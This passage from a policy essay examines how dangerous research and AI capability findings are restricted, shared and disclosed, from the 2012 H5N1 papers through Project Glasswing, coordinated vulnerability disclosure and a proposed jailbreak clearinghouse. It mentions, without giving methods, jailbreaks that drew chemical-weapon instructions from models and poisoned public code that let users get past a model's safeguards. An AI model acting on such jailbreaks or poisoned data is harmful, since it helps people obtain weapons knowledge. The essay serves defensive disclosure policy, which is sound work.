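The government never built it. One obstacle was export control law, which limits the transfer abroad of goods and knowledge useful for weapons. Basic research is normally exempt, but only if scientists share the results openly. *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), an NPR story carried by the station GBH, explains that the two groups lost the exemption when they agreed to limit distribution, and both American and Dutch controls took effect. It was then illegal to send the details abroad without a licence, although the plan was meant to get them to flu researchers around the world. The NSABB needed export licences before foreign experts could read the revised papers at its own meeting, and those experts saw only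 paper copies that they had to hand back.

Secrecy also posed a diplomatic problem. Countries send flu viruses to the World Health Organization (WHO) under an agreement that gives them a share in the benefits of the research. Some might have taken secrecy as a breach and stopped sending samples. No one had decided who would store the papers, who would judge each applicant, or what would happen to a scientist who passed the details on.

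In February 2012 the WHO held a meeting of 22 experts, mostly flu researchers, who recommended full publication after a delay. CIDRAP (2012), a news service on infectious disease, reports that they opposed publishing redacted versions mainly because it would be too hard to find a quick and lawful way to share the redacted details. Two participants disagreed, one of them Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB. Richard Ebright, a biologist who wanted stricter safety rules for such research, told Butler that many flu researchers had already seen the papers, so restricting them would achieve little.

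The NSABB met again at the end of March and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains the reversal. Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers, and the majority now thought that the mutated viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, and that the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in nature. The minority still thought Fouchier's paper could be directly misused and doubted that its benefits would come soon.

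The board didn't rank its reasons, so it is hard to say how much the lack of a restricted-access system influenced its reversal. Michael Imperiale, a board member, told NPR that officials had said a system "for only some people and not others" wouldn't be possible. CIDRAP's *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* reports that he called this a major factor in the reversal. A board that sees some value in a paper has a strong reason to publish it all if the only alternative is to publish nothing.

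*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and its editors announced the same day that they would not redact papers or limit access to them in future. Dutch export controls held up Fouchier's paper for longer, and *Science* published it in June. The editors of *Science* favoured an international system for giving access to people with a need to know. In March, the NSABB had urged the American government to develop a system quickly because the board expected more findings of this kind.

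AI developers could run into the same export rules. According to Gottron and Shea, American law treats showing controlled technical information to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. The controls cover listed technologies, including some dangerous pathogens. If a developer restricted a biological finding to approved readers, it might therefore need a licence to show the finding to some employees who are foreign citizens. It should find out whether it needs one before it has to share anything urgently.

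### The IBBIS arrangement

Thirteen years later, a company and a non-profit did set up a system of this kind. Companies that make DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences as a safeguard against biological weapons. In late 2023, researchers led by Microsoft began to study whether AI tools for designing proteins could defeat this screening. They used AI to redesign dangerous proteins such as the poison ricin, working only on computers, and found that some of the new versions got past the screening.

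Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers kept this finding confidential while they worked with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers on improved screening software. They published in *Science* in October 2025, after companies had adopted the fix. While preparing the paper, they also had to decide how much of the data and code to release, since other scientists would need it to check the work but an attacker could use it to repeat the work. Some of the government agencies and outside experts they consulted wanted everything published, while others urged restraint.

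Microsoft gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve each request, and approved researchers sign a usage agreement with non-disclosure terms. The material is sorted by hazard into several tiers, which include low-risk summaries at the bottom, sensitive technical data in the middle and critical software at the top.

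Gottron and Shea had listed the questions that any such system would have to settle. The IBBIS arrangement answers most of them.

| Question in 2013 | Answer in the IBBIS arrangement |
|---|---|
| Which information is too dangerous to publish? | The project sorted its data and code by potential hazard |
| Who stores it? | IBBIS, with an endowment from the project and provision for a successor if IBBIS closes |
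| Who decides on access, now and later? | A committee of biosecurity experts |
| What stops recipients from passing it on? | A signed agreement tailored to the user |
| How can it cross borders lawfully? | Microsoft doesn't explain this |

The rules also let IBBIS release material once the danger has passed, a provision many access schemes lack. This provision would be even more important for capability findings, since open-weight models may match a secret capability within months.

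Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. In its account, Microsoft doesn't say how many researchers have applied, how many the committee has refused or how long a decision takes, and there appears to be no public record of use. So the arrangement shows that such a system can be created, but not yet that it works well. It also had three advantages that the flu papers lacked, and a developer with an urgent finding may have none of them. The researchers planned it before publication, the affected companies had already repaired their software, and Microsoft could pay for it indefinitely.

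### Project Glasswing

IBBIS controls access to documents and software, and Anthropic has done the same with a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it had accidentally revealed in March, and decided that the model was too dangerous for general release. In Project Glasswing, selected organisations use it to find and repair security flaws before attackers have anything similar. According to the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026), those invited included security experts from American intelligence agencies and from other companies, including Anthropic's rivals. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, put the number of participants at approximately forty companies, while Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* put it at about fifty companies and organisations.

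A restricted model is easier to control than a restricted document, which any recipient can forward. The developer can keep the model on servers it controls, log every request and close an account at once. But the results leave those servers, and each participant builds up a list of flaws in its own software and in programs that thousands of others use. An accidental release of such a list could help attackers who have never used Mythos. Anthropic relied on confidentiality agreements to protect these lists.

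Congressman Josh Gottheimer objected that the agreements went too far because, as he understood the terms, they barred participants from telling any other organisation about critical flaws they had found. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), a release from his office, reprints his letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under those terms, if a large hospital with access to Mythos found a flaw in software that smaller hospitals also use, it couldn't warn them, even though they can't get Mythos themselves. Gottheimer accepted some vetting of those who receive warnings, but wanted Anthropic to cancel that part of the agreement. He asked the same of OpenAI for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

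Anthropic replied, in a statement to the *Wall Street Journal* that Gizmodo repeats, that confidentiality was "something partners asked for at the outset". That is plausible, since a bank wouldn't want another participant to reveal a flaw in its payment system. But this concern doesn't explain why a hospital should keep quiet about a flaw it found itself in software from an outside supplier.

The strongest reason for broad confidentiality is that a warning to two hundred small hospitals is likely to leak, and attackers may learn of the flaw before the supplier has repaired it. This is a good reason to tell the supplier first and give the hospitals only what they need to protect themselves, such as advice to disconnect a device, but it doesn't require a ban on warnings.

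On 18 May, Gottheimer's office announced that Anthropic now allowed participants to share information about urgent cyber threats with trusted partners and others affected. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the project had matured and that the agreements had evolved to let participants share key information broadly, including outside Glasswing. On the same day Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, published an account of its tests of Mythos Preview. Its chief security officer, Grant Bourzikas, wrote that the model could combine several minor flaws, which companies usually leave unrepaired, into one serious attack, and he offered to compare notes with other teams doing similar work.

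OpenAI had announced a more open programme, Daybreak, about a week earlier. According to Gizmodo, anyone could fill in a short form to ask OpenAI to scan their code with its latest cybersecurity model, and chief executive Sam Altman wanted to work with as many companies as possible. Small companies with no chance of an invitation to Glasswing could apply to Daybreak.

Glasswing's participants use the model themselves, so Anthropic has to choose people it trusts with a powerful tool. If OpenAI runs the scans, an applicant gets only a report on one set of code, so approving the wrong applicant does less damage. OpenAI would still need to check who owns the code, because an attacker could submit publicly available software that other people rely on and ask for a list of its flaws.

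### Who is left out

Any access list leaves out people who could have helped. Gottheimer complained that Glasswing excluded small, medium and large organisations in many industries. Small AI developers left off the list also learn less than their rivals on it, as with the Frontier Model Forum's closed exchange. A security expert told the Washington Examiner that Anthropic's warnings were hype meant to help it corner the market.

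Restricted access makes that accusation hard to answer. If only a few dozen organisations can test a model, and all have signed confidentiality agreements, outsiders have to take the developer's word for how dangerous it is. Cloudflare's account gave them some evidence from a company that didn't build Mythos, but testers could discuss results openly only after the developer relaxed its terms. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its reasons for secrecy should let at least a few independent testers publish their overall conclusions from the start.

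Errors also last longer when few people can look for them. The NSABB gave its first advice on the flu papers in private, from manuscripts that later needed important clarification. At the WHO meeting, a wider group of specialists questioned the authors and saw data that the board hadn't had. Most of the board then took a different view of the danger. The same could happen with a capability finding. If testers overestimate what a model can do, for instance because the test answers were in its training data, a restricted group may spend months preparing for a threat that doesn't exist. An underestimate is worse, since the developer may release a dangerous model. A restricted group should therefore include people who didn't work on the finding and are allowed to repeat the test.

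Access restrictions also slow down research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, a March 2026 blog post by an author at the University of Virginia, praises a proposal to sort biological data into levels of restriction. But it suggests that the proposal might have restricted much of the early research on the COVID-19 virus, such as studies of how mutations helped it enter cells or escape antibodies. In an emergency, the people who urgently need access often haven't been vetted in advance. A scheme can allow for this with a fast procedure, such as a decision within 24 hours by someone on call, though hurried vetting will lead to more mistakes.

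Similar trade-offs arise for specialised AI tools. Carter's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the non-profit NTI, proposes controlled access to tools that malicious actors could use to engineer pathogens. Its stated aims include protecting innovation. Checking thousands of applicants for a tool with many legitimate users takes far more work than checking applicants for one hazardous annex, and each wrongful refusal delays useful research.

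### Who decides who may be warned

Under most of these arrangements, whoever holds the secret also decides who hears about it. Even a developer with good judgement has commercial interests, and could warn its own customers before its competitors' customers or delay a warning that would embarrass it. Statutory whistleblower protection helps some individuals who report a danger, but it doesn't give a hospital the right to warn other hospitals.

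Glasswing's participants got more freedom because a member of Congress heard about the terms and objected in public. Public objection is a poor safeguard for agreements that no outsider has seen. It would be better for agreements to permit warnings from the start. Participants could be allowed to tell a software supplier about a flaw at once, and to give other affected organisations protective advice without the attack code. The developer could object to a particular warning, but only within a day or two and with a reason.

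Another option is the IBBIS model, in which an outside committee decides who gets access. The committee has no product to sell, although the programme's money came from the project whose restricted material it oversees. A committee for capability findings would need to work much faster than one that reviews academic requests, and its members would have to see enough of the dangerous material to judge.

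Governments can also take the decision away from the developer. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to Anthropic's latest models (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*). A bipartisan group of House members called this "a significant new application of export control authorities" to AI and asked whether other companies should expect the same. The flu researchers had learned in 2012 that export controls can stop scientists from sharing a finding even after experts have agreed that they should. A developer that relies on foreign partners to test a model or repair software needs to know which of them it could still lawfully contact if the government imposed such controls.

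## Proposals for coordinated handling

Glasswing's participants, the flu researchers and Developer A all had to decide who should hear about a danger, and when. Software companies and security researchers have a routine for this, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and most proposals for joint handling of AI findings borrow from it. No body appears to coordinate disclosure for dangerous capabilities in general yet. In November 2026, Anthropic and a group of cryptographers tried a similar process for a finding about encryption.

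### How software flaws become public

A disclosure usually starts when a finder, often an independent researcher, discovers a flaw in a program and privately tells the vendor, the company that makes the program. The vendor confirms the flaw and writes a patch to fix it. Meanwhile, both sides keep an embargo, an agreed period in which those who know of a finding do not publish it, so that defenders have time to prepare. Once the patch is out, the finder or the vendor publishes an advisory for users that describes the flaw and lists the versions to replace. If the flaw affects several vendors, or the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can go to a coordinator, a body that receives reports, assesses them and passes them to those who can act.

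The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), it has taken reports, coordinated fixes among vendors and arranged embargoes since 1988. Under the older norms they describe, a researcher accepted an embargo of a few months but could still warn affected parties privately, and no vendor could suppress a finding permanently.

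An end date on confidentiality gives whoever finds a flaw leverage over the vendor. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days to issue a patch before it publishes the details. A vendor that ignores the report knows its customers will hear about the flaw anyway. A confidentiality agreement with no end date removes that pressure.

### Where the comparison breaks down

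A vendor can fix a software flaw without removing anything customers want, but a dangerous capability is often the same skill that customers pay for, since a model that finds flaws for an attacker also finds them for a defender. The developer can add filters or limit who uses the model, but neither removes the ability.

Jailbreaks are closer to ordinary flaws, though developers disagree about how close. Google has said that a disclosure programme isn't the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

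Several models may share a dangerous capability. If Developer A restricts its own model, Developer B's model may still have the capability, and an open-weight model may gain it within months. Publishing the finding as soon as A is ready would then expose everyone who relies on B.

The people who need to act on a finding may all work outside AI development. A finding about biology may concern companies that make DNA to order, and a finding about medical software may concern hospitals. They far outnumber the vendors in a typical software case, which makes an embargo harder to keep. Suppose again that each holder independently has a 1% chance of leaking the secret, this time over the length of the embargo. The chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five vendors and about 87% with 200 hospitals. A coordinator would do better to send the hospitals only protective advice and keep the finding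 itself within a small group.

Finally, an embargo on a software vulnerability has a natural end, which is the release of the patch. Capabilities have no equivalent, so the coordinator has to choose a date or a condition for ending the embargo, such as the release of an open-weight model with the same ability.

### The encryption finding of November 2026

Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to look for weaknesses in lattice-based cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The models found a quantum algorithm that could, in theory, solve some of the underlying mathematical problems faster than any known method. Two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on such problems. Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the papers on 30 November (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum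 research is a reason to pay attention*), in effect a two-week embargo.

Several of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts that, according to its website, will advise on how to disclose a break and tell those affected. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on the same day as Anthropic's papers, concluded that the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks against the standards as people use them today. It would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The group's concern is about the longer term. If engineers scaled the standards up in a certain way, security against quantum attack would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The group also expects others to improve the attack.

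No single company could have patched this, because nobody owns the mathematics and thousands of organisations are building on it. American agencies must move their most important systems to quantum-resistant key exchange by the end of 2030 and to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The remaining systems have until 2035. CIRG therefore advised users to continue the move, choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes that are based on different mathematics, and design systems that let them replace any one scheme quickly.

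A finding from July had been much easier to deal with. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found a stronger attack on HAWK, a signature scheme being considered for standardisation, and that HAWK's designers later withdrew the scheme. Withdrawal is about the closest thing to a patch for a broken mathematical scheme, and it caused little disruption because HAWK was not yet a standard.

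The attack method apparently stayed private until Anthropic published it, but word that something was coming spread earlier. On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about an approaching breakthrough, adding that it would not endanger systems in use. The next day the *Guardian* reported rumours about AI laboratories and encryption. By then many people had the wrong finding in mind. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) cites a blog post by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, which explained that the rumours mainly concerned a fast way to factor large numbers. Such a method would have broken RSA, which protects much of today's internet traffic.

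On 29 November an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, posted a link to the review group's new website, which listed a "forthcoming statement". The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, and he had to explain that it was not an announcement. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that experts complained to CNN that a lack of information was causing undue panic online and in boardrooms.

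A coordinator could have prepared a short statement, such as "The result does not affect RSA or any system now in use", which would have corrected the rumour without revealing the method. Anthropic could also have published a few days early. The confusion did little lasting harm because the attack is impractical. If it had been practical, attackers would have learned from the same rumours which field to search while defenders were still waiting for details.

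CIRG isn't yet a full coordinator. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and Mediasat noted at the launch that CIRG's website didn't explain how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority. Anthropic decided whom to tell and when to publish. Still, users got an independent assessment, which Anthropic couldn't have provided itself, on the day they learned of the attack.

### The early warning system proposed in 2024

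O'Brien and colleagues had proposed a general version of such a process two years earlier, with three roles loosely based on software vulnerability disclosure. A finder, such as a developer or an independent researcher, produces evidence of a capability. A coordinator, which they would place inside the US government, receives the evidence through mandatory or voluntary reports and forwards the noteworthy ones to defenders, who analyse them further and respond. Developers and agencies could still talk directly, since the process is meant to guarantee only a minimum of sharing.

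Some defenders in this scheme have no counterpart in software disclosure. Compute providers, which rent out the chips that models run on, could add security, keep records, check that developers comply with restrictions and help enforce them.

O'Brien and colleagues make seven recommendations. They ask Congress to appoint the coordinator, strengthen reporting duties and fund the US AI Safety Institute so that more agencies can take part in testing models. They want either Congress or the president to decide which agency leads the response to each kind of danger. They say developers should give outside researchers a clear way to report capabilities, keep incident response plans, build working relationships with defenders and help identify capabilities useful for defence. They also recommend a common language for reports and triage, which NIST, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute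 or the Frontier Model Forum could develop.

Triage means sorting reports by urgency. The suggested model is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a method for triaging software flaws. In CISA's version, an analyst asks whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, whether an attack could be automated, how much control an attacker would gain, and how badly the public could be affected. The answers lead to one of four responses, ranging from monitoring the flaw to acting immediately. For a capability, an analyst might instead ask whether a model with that capability is on the market, how much skill a user still needs, and whether any defence exists.

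Coordinated handling only helps if people agree on what to report. Many experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought the existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. With vague definitions, a company that fears liability for not reporting may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while another may report nothing because it isn't sure that legal protections would cover its report.

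Two invented cases illustrate the process. In the cyber case, a developer finds before release that its model has an offensive capability, and the government and AI developers use that capability to defend critical infrastructure. In practice, the developer would report the test result and hold back the release. The coordinator would pass the report to the agency responsible for, say, electricity, and the agency would choose grid operators whose software the model could examine in a closed environment. The developer would release the model only after the operators had repaired what it found. The scheme works here because only the developer has the capability, so the delay hinders attackers more than defenders.

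Coordinated handling is harder in the biological case, where someone improves an open-source design tool so that it gives real help in designing pathogens. Anyone can already download the tool, so there is no release to postpone. An embargo might keep attention away from the tool for a while but could not withdraw it. The government can only track progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

Some of the institutions in the plan have changed. The existing reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). California has since introduced incident reports, and other states will follow, but a test result alone doesn't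 trigger a report. The coordinator would therefore have to depend mostly on voluntary reports, at least for now, and need a host with more stable leadership.

### What a coordinator could do about the annex

The 2024 process is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before a capability becomes public. Once Developer A's annex is on thirteen computers outside the company, some of that time may already be gone. A coordinator could still do several things that A and B can't easily do for each other.

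In a recall, a coordinator could take on the independent auditor's job of confirming who holds copies. It could also deal directly with developer B's contractor, so developer A wouldn't have to learn who the contractor is or what else B is testing.

The coordinator could also set the embargo. A would probably like everyone to stay silent indefinitely, while B may want to publish research that touches on the method. The coordinator could propose ninety days, ending early if the method appears in public and extended only if a named defender is partway through a repair. It should agree on the text of a public statement at the start, in case rumours spread as they did in November.

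The most delicate task is to warn other developers without describing the method. The coordinator could tell them that a technique for eliciting a certain kind of cyberattack from a certain class of models is no longer under its finder's control. It could ask them to retest their models with more tools and more attempts, and to report whether the ability appears. More people would then know that such a technique exists, but the warning would not name A or the technique. Each developer would decide on its own how to respond, which would also reduce the risk of breaching competition law.

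Some developers would retest and find nothing because the method is hard to discover. The coordinator could then act as an outside evaluator and run the test for them, but it would need a copy of the annex, bringing the number of copies outside A to fourteen. The extra copy is probably worth the risk if the finding may apply to several companies' models. If B is the only other company with a comparable model, A and B can do without the extra copy.

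### An information sharing centre for AI

Many industries, including banks and hospitals, have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which companies exchange warnings about attacks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an equivalent for AI. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend in *AI Integrity* that the Department of Homeland Security set one up so that frontier developers and national security agencies can exchange intelligence about threats.

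One proposal is mainly concerned with secret tampering with models. It describes a researcher, working alone, who placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek used the repositories as training data, and the text let users get past the resulting model's safeguards. The proposal also cites work by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. Poisoned public data may affect every developer that collects it, so a warning from one developer is immediately useful to the others.

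A capability finding fits this arrangement less well. The members of a centre normally face the same attackers and can each act on the same warning, but a capability finding may require action from a hospital or DNA company, which would not belong to a centre for AI developers. The AI centre could send protective advice through the hospitals' own centre, which already knows whom to contact, instead of taking the time to build a new list.

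Legal protection for sharing also varies by type of finding. Details of poisoned data might qualify as cyber threat indicators under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but a biology result would not. A centre that handled findings of all kinds would need a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects those who share under stated conditions. To help when a finding is shared by accident, the safe harbour should cover the sender's notice of its mistake and the recipient's report of where the copies went, since a lawyer might otherwise advise against putting either admission in writing. It should not excuse a company for causing the danger, or companies could escape liability by reporting it.

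### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

The most complete recent proposal comes from Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Both have tried to report jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. The evidence included partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, but he got only an automated reply.

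Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that most developers have no official channel for reporting jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a researcher must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms bar participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. If the same jailbreak works on another company's model, it isn't clear whether the researcher may warn that company.

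Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks differently from biological ones. After the US government suspended access to its Fable 5 model over an alleged cyber jailbreak, the company opened a reporting channel that anyone can use without a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected developers and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. Another reason may be that a published method for getting biological weapons advice is harder to make safe afterwards. That is a reason to withhold the prompts, but it doesn't explain a ban on telling another developer.

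Under one proposal, developers would narrow their confidentiality agreements with researchers now. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could notify governments and other affected developers. Later, an independent clearinghouse would accept reports year-round, check submitters' identities and grade each jailbreak on a common scale. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would help the researcher publish, pay a reward from a fund that developers contribute to, and release statistics on how long repairs took.

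Unlike a private agreement between A and B, simultaneous notice gives no developer a head start, and the finder doesn't have to guess who else is affected. But a dozen organisations may receive a working jailbreak at once. The clearinghouse could reduce that risk by sending a general description first and giving the full prompt only to developers whose models fail a test.

If somebody posts the jailbreak online during the embargo, there is no longer a reason for delay, and the clearinghouse should immediately tell users which models are affected. Developers would still need the technical details to fix those models. The proposal doesn't specify who would decide that an embargo has failed, but a coordinator that already has everyone's contact details would be the obvious choice.

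Some of the infrastructure for coordinated handling already exists. In July 2026, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is at an early stage and depends on developers' voluntary participation. Some developers may stay out for fear of liability, because acknowledging a report creates a record that plaintiffs could later use.

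### The American pre-release framework

On 4 August 2026, US officials met leading AI companies at the White House, and those present agreed to a voluntary framework for the government to review some frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration did not plan to publish the framework.

Most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed sources. Once a model is nearly ready to launch, its developer can hand it over for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, but one source said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Under an order that President Trump signed in June, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count, and the tests for this may be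 classified. Several officials share the review and keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs. The developer's staff may have limited access to the model during the review.

The framework gives the government a model to test, so the government may be the one to discover a dangerous capability. Thirty days could be enough to patch a few urgent flaws with the model's help, but not to prepare a hospital system or replace equipment. The public doesn't know whether officials must tell the developer what they find, or whether they would warn a second developer whose model might have the same capability. The list of "trusted partners" who get early access to the most powerful models is also secret. Open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release, appear to be outside the framework.

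As of early December, the framework had no public text and apparently no basis in statute. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reported "no new laws, no real enforcement" since Amodei's essay in September. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would give oversight to a civilian body.

In September, six companies signed a separate voluntary accord at the White House covering their internal controls. On 3 December the White House announced that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor could check whether a developer handles its findings carefully, but nothing announced so far provides for auditors to warn other companies.

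### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the safety cooperation OpenAI described on 15 September includes work on it. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan for a body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

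*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Its standards would cover testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers were still undecided. FINRA can fine or expel a broker, and a federal regulator supervises it, so the comparison is of little use until the new body has enforcement powers and outside supervision.

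The companies had initially wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of the original report, adds that the working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Some members doubted that CAISI has the resources to test frontier models alone.

The Authority appears not to have launched by early December 2026, so descriptions of it as already operating may be wrong. Its planned reporting standards would help a coordinator because companies would describe incidents in the same way. But the standards would not apply to the annex unless they also cover test results and misdirected files.

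The table compares the designs on the points that would matter most to A and B.

| Design | Who receives a finding | Who decides what happens next | Protection for those who share | What it could offer after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' early warning system | A coordinator in the US government, then selected defenders | The coordinator, with lead agencies | Clearer law, which Congress would have to provide | Contacts and response plans made in advance |
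| ISAC for AI | Developers and security agencies | Probably each recipient for itself | The 2015 Act for cyber indicators, little for other findings | Fast warnings among members |
| Jailbreak clearinghouse | All affected developers and government bodies, at once | The clearinghouse grades and sets the embargo | Narrower non-disclosure agreements | One body that can end the embargo and inform users |
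| US pre-release framework | Federal reviewers | Several officials; the NSA director chooses the models | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Standards Authority | Undecided | Undecided | None announced | Common rules for incident reports |

Another group of companies made a looser promise in November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed a call from Paris that commits the companies to give early warnings and work out collective responses. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

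### The danger of a central store

A body that collects dangerous methods from every developer is a more attractive target than a single developer such as A, because a thief who breaks into it gets everyone's findings. Its staff can also send the wrong file, as A's employee did.

The usual reply is that the coordinator does not need the full finding. For triage, it needs to know only that a model has the capability, what result was measured and how far the information has spread. The finder can keep the method and send it directly to a developer that needs it, and does not have to share the harmful output with anyone. The coordinator's records would still be useful to an attacker, because they show which models are worth targeting, so the coordinator should delete entries when they are no longer useful.

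This reply works less well for a clearinghouse that grades jailbreaks, since a grader has to see the prompt work. The clearinghouse could examine the most dangerous jailbreaks on the finder's system and keep only the grade. That would be slower, but such cases would be rarer than ordinary reports.

### Governments that may use what they learn

Officials who receive a cyber finding may prefer to use it for spying. The NSA once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret so it could use it in its own operations. After someone stole the agency's tools, it reportedly warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the attack code in April. In May, a malicious program called WannaCry used that code to spread through computers without the patch, including many in British hospitals.

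The episode supports the objection, since what the agency kept secret was used to attack the public. It also shows that telling the vendor is useful even after a leak, because anyone who installed the patch in those two months was safe from that attack.

Under the current framework, the same agency's director decides which models to review. Trahan argues that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". A law could also forbid officials from using a reported finding for anything except defence. Both safeguards could fail, because a civilian agency would probably ask the intelligence services to help it judge a serious cyber finding, and outsiders could not easily tell what those services did with it.

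Telling the affected vendor and the government about a flaw at the same time, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for jailbreaks, is a better precaution than avoiding governments altogether. Governments can pay for vaccines or order grid operators to act. If the vendor already knows about the flaw, the government can't keep it unpatched just by staying silent.

### Rules written by the largest firms

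David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals for mandatory audits and risk assessments "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. According to Ya Libnan, he argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they have a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

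AI safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that users can download and alter. This supports including small firms, but it doesn't show that the three largest laboratories should write the rules. The Standards Authority's founders don't expect to assess Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, but its standards could apply to them later. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear a new barrier to entry, particularly for open-source developers who would have no part in writing the standards.

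The objection applies more to audits than to warnings, because an audit costs a small company money, whereas a warning about a shared weakness saves it work. A coordinator could therefore cover its running costs by charging large developers, and let small ones report and receive protective advice for free. It would still have to refuse some small developers access to the most dangerous methods, but they should at least be able to ask someone other than their competitors to review the refusal.
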